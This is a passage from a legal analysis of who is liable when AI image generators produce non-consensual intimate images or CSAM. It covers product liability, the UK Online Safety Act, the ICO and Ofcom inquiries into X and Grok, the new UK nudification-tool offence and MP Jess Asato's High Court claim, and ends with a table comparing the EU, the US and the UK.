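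If the photo app's maker loosens the filter and doesn't add an output check, the finished editor may be defective even though the model works as described. The model's developer then has the better defence, but a weaker one if it recommended the looser setting for this kind of app. If the filter fails at the default setting because of a weakness the developer knew about, the component itself may be defective and the victim could sue both companies.

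An open-weight model is harder to classify. Its developer could compare it to sheet steel, which isn't defective just because somebody can make a weapon from it. That comparison fits a general model with reasonable refusals better than one that its developer trained on pornography and released without refusals.

A deployer that has to pay a victim may be able to recover part of the money from the developer. But its contract with the developer can reverse this if it includes an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement.

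### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search engines and services that let users share content with each other. AI pictures that users share on such a service count as user-generated content, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). The company running the service must assess the risk of illegal content, and reassess it before making a significant change. It must also take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the most serious illegal material, remove such material quickly once it knows about it, and protect children from pornography.

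A chatbot falls outside the Act if it doesn't connect users with each other, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. Adding a filter that blocks all pornography can therefore take a standalone generator out of the Act. This is reasonable if the filter works, but the regulator, Ofcom, then cannot use the Act to check whether the generator still makes violent images or fake news photos.

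Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. On 3 February it said that the Act's limits kept xAI outside the investigation (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). Its staff were due to test X and Grok in February and March with accounts Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

By October Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on reports and complaints. It dropped the question of children's access to pornography because X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see some of it. Ofcom still hadn't reached a provisional decision on the rest nine months after opening the case. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

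Ofcom got some changes without a ruling. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, agreed early in the year to stop the standalone Grok service from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes, and it later blocked users with British internet addresses from generating pornography on the service. Ofcom hasn't published failure rates for either restriction. Reuters reporters were still getting sexualised pictures from the chatbot in late January, so a promise to add a filter isn't good evidence that the filter works.

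The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 could close part of the gap. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), it lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services that produce illegal content or help people commit the most serious offences. Until ministers use that power, standalone generators remain only partly covered. The 2026 Act also requires platforms and search engines to deal with reported intimate images within 48 hours, and makes it a crime to ignore an Ofcom decision requiring them to remove such images.

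### The Information Commissioner's investigation

Data protection law applies to companies that the Online Safety Act does not cover. An uploaded photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and the company that edits it must process it lawfully and fairly, whether or not the result appears on a social network.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened formal investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. It said it would examine whether the companies had built adequate safeguards into Grok's design and deployment. The ICO has not announced an outcome. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to City AM's *ICO opens probe into Elon Musk’s Grok AI over sexualised content*.

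This route also helps victims because a bikini edit uses their personal data just as a nude edit does, so the regulator doesn't have to decide how much of the body the picture shows. The law is less useful against gore or fake scenes that don't involve a real person.

### The crime of supplying a nudification tool

Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. This includes software and online services. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, a fine or both. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), written by two government ministers, explains that the offence targets the people and companies that design and supply the tools, not those who use them.

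A court decides what a tool is for by considering how a reasonable person would see it in all the circumstances, so a company can't avoid the offence by writing "for entertainment only" in its terms. A site that advertises undressing is clearly covered by the offence, even if it says all its customers have consent. A reasonable person wouldn't normally think PowerPoint's image generator was supplied for undressing people, and one successful bypass of its safety filter wouldn't change this.

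Cases between these two are harder. Suppose a photo editor has become popular because it can digitally undress people in photos, and its owner knows this, promotes the feature with suggestive advertisements and leaves it on. A court could find that the owner now supplies the editor for that use, whatever its original purpose.

The company then has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from making intimate images without the person's consent. This standard is demanding because a company whose image editor has a good prompt filter but no output check may have taken some reasonable steps and still missed an obvious one. The British offence covers fewer products than the EU ban but allows a narrower defence for those it covers.

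English law also defines an intimate image more broadly than the EU ban does. The definition can include a picture of someone wearing only underwear, so it arguably covers some bikini edits.

Companies that only host a tool have more protection. A service that stores a nudification tool for an independent user commits no offence if it didn't know what the tool was and removed it promptly on finding out. That could protect a site that hosts thousands of open-weight models, unless it leaves a nudification model online after a warning. The law covers acts abroad by UK nationals and companies formed in the UK, so a foreign developer with no British company may be harder to prosecute.

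Directors and managers can also go to prison if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* describes a wider change in the same Act, which makes a company criminally liable when a senior manager commits a crime within the apparent scope of their authority. A manager who decides to keep a nudification feature because it attracts subscribers could therefore make the company guilty.

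A separate offence covers tools made or adapted to generate CSAM. It extends to possession as well as supply, applies across the UK and carries up to five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. It does not appear to have taken effect yet.

Since February 2026, it has been a crime for users to create, or ask someone else to create, an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent (Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026)). Unlike the American Take It Down Act, the British offence applies even if the user never shares the picture.

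### Is there a duty to prevent misuse?

British law has some "failure to prevent" offences. For example, a company can be guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe and the company had no adequate procedures to stop this. No equivalent offence makes a company guilty whenever a customer uses its image generator to abuse somebody.

In March the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The amendments were most likely left out of the final Act. Wiggin lists the offence as part of the Act, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described it as a proposal in June, six weeks after the Act became law, and Osborne Clarke mentions only the ministers' power to make new rules.

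The "all reasonable steps" defence is the closest thing to a duty to prevent, but it matters only after a prosecutor has shown that the product was supplied for making intimate images. The maker of an ordinary photo editor with a mediocre filter faces more risk from the Information Commissioner or a private lawsuit than from prosecution.

### Jess Asato's claim

Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London in June. The claim is believed to be the first under English law over intimate deepfakes, according to Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI*. After she criticised Grok in January, users made fake images of her in a bikini, and a video that, her office said, showed her being chloroformed before a sexual assault.

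Asato alleges that xAI broke data protection law and misused her private information (Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*). Her lawyers want the company held accountable for its design choices. The Next Web's *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* identifies authorship as the central problem, similar to the American dispute over Section 230. But English law has no immunity as broad as Section 230, and data protection law covers how a company handles a person's photo as well as what it publishes.

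xAI could say that the user decided why and how to alter the picture. But xAI decided which edits Grok would perform, ran the software and chose the filter. More than one party can be responsible for the same processing, so the court doesn't have to choose between them.

In July Asato also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making such images of her (The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If "effective" means that no bypass can succeed, no company could comply. If xAI has to recognise Asato in every upload, it will need to keep a template of her face and compare it with other people's photos, which creates its own privacy problem.

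A rule against sexualised edits of any realistic person would protect her without identifying her, and protect everyone else too. The court could enforce it by requiring regular tests with a stated failure rate and a deadline for repairing bypasses. The court hasn't yet ruled on the claim or the order.

### How the jurisdictions compare

In this table, "deployer" has its ordinary meaning, not the AI Act's. A company that both trains and offers a model has the duties in both columns.

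| | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Give documentation to companies that build on its general-purpose model, with an exemption for some open-source models | As the AI Act provider, have adequate safeguards against NCII and CSAM and correct known misuse; platforms must also remove illegal content they know about | Businesses must not use a system to make banned images; national criminal law covers private users |
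| US, federal law | No filter standard; avoid unfair or deceptive practices | The same, and platforms must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Do not knowingly share or threaten to share NCII; do not make or possess CSAM |
| US, state law and civil claims | Possible liability for a defective model; Texas bans systems built solely to make unlawful sexual images | Take reasonable care and offer a reasonably safe design, unless Section 230 blocks the claim; make honest claims about the filter | Obey state deepfake laws; victims may also sue |
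| UK | Do not make or supply a nudification tool; protect any personal data it processes | The same, with "all reasonable steps" as a defence to the nudification offence; platforms and search engines must also assess risks and act on illegal content | Do not create, request or share intimate deepfakes without consent; do not make or possess CSAM |
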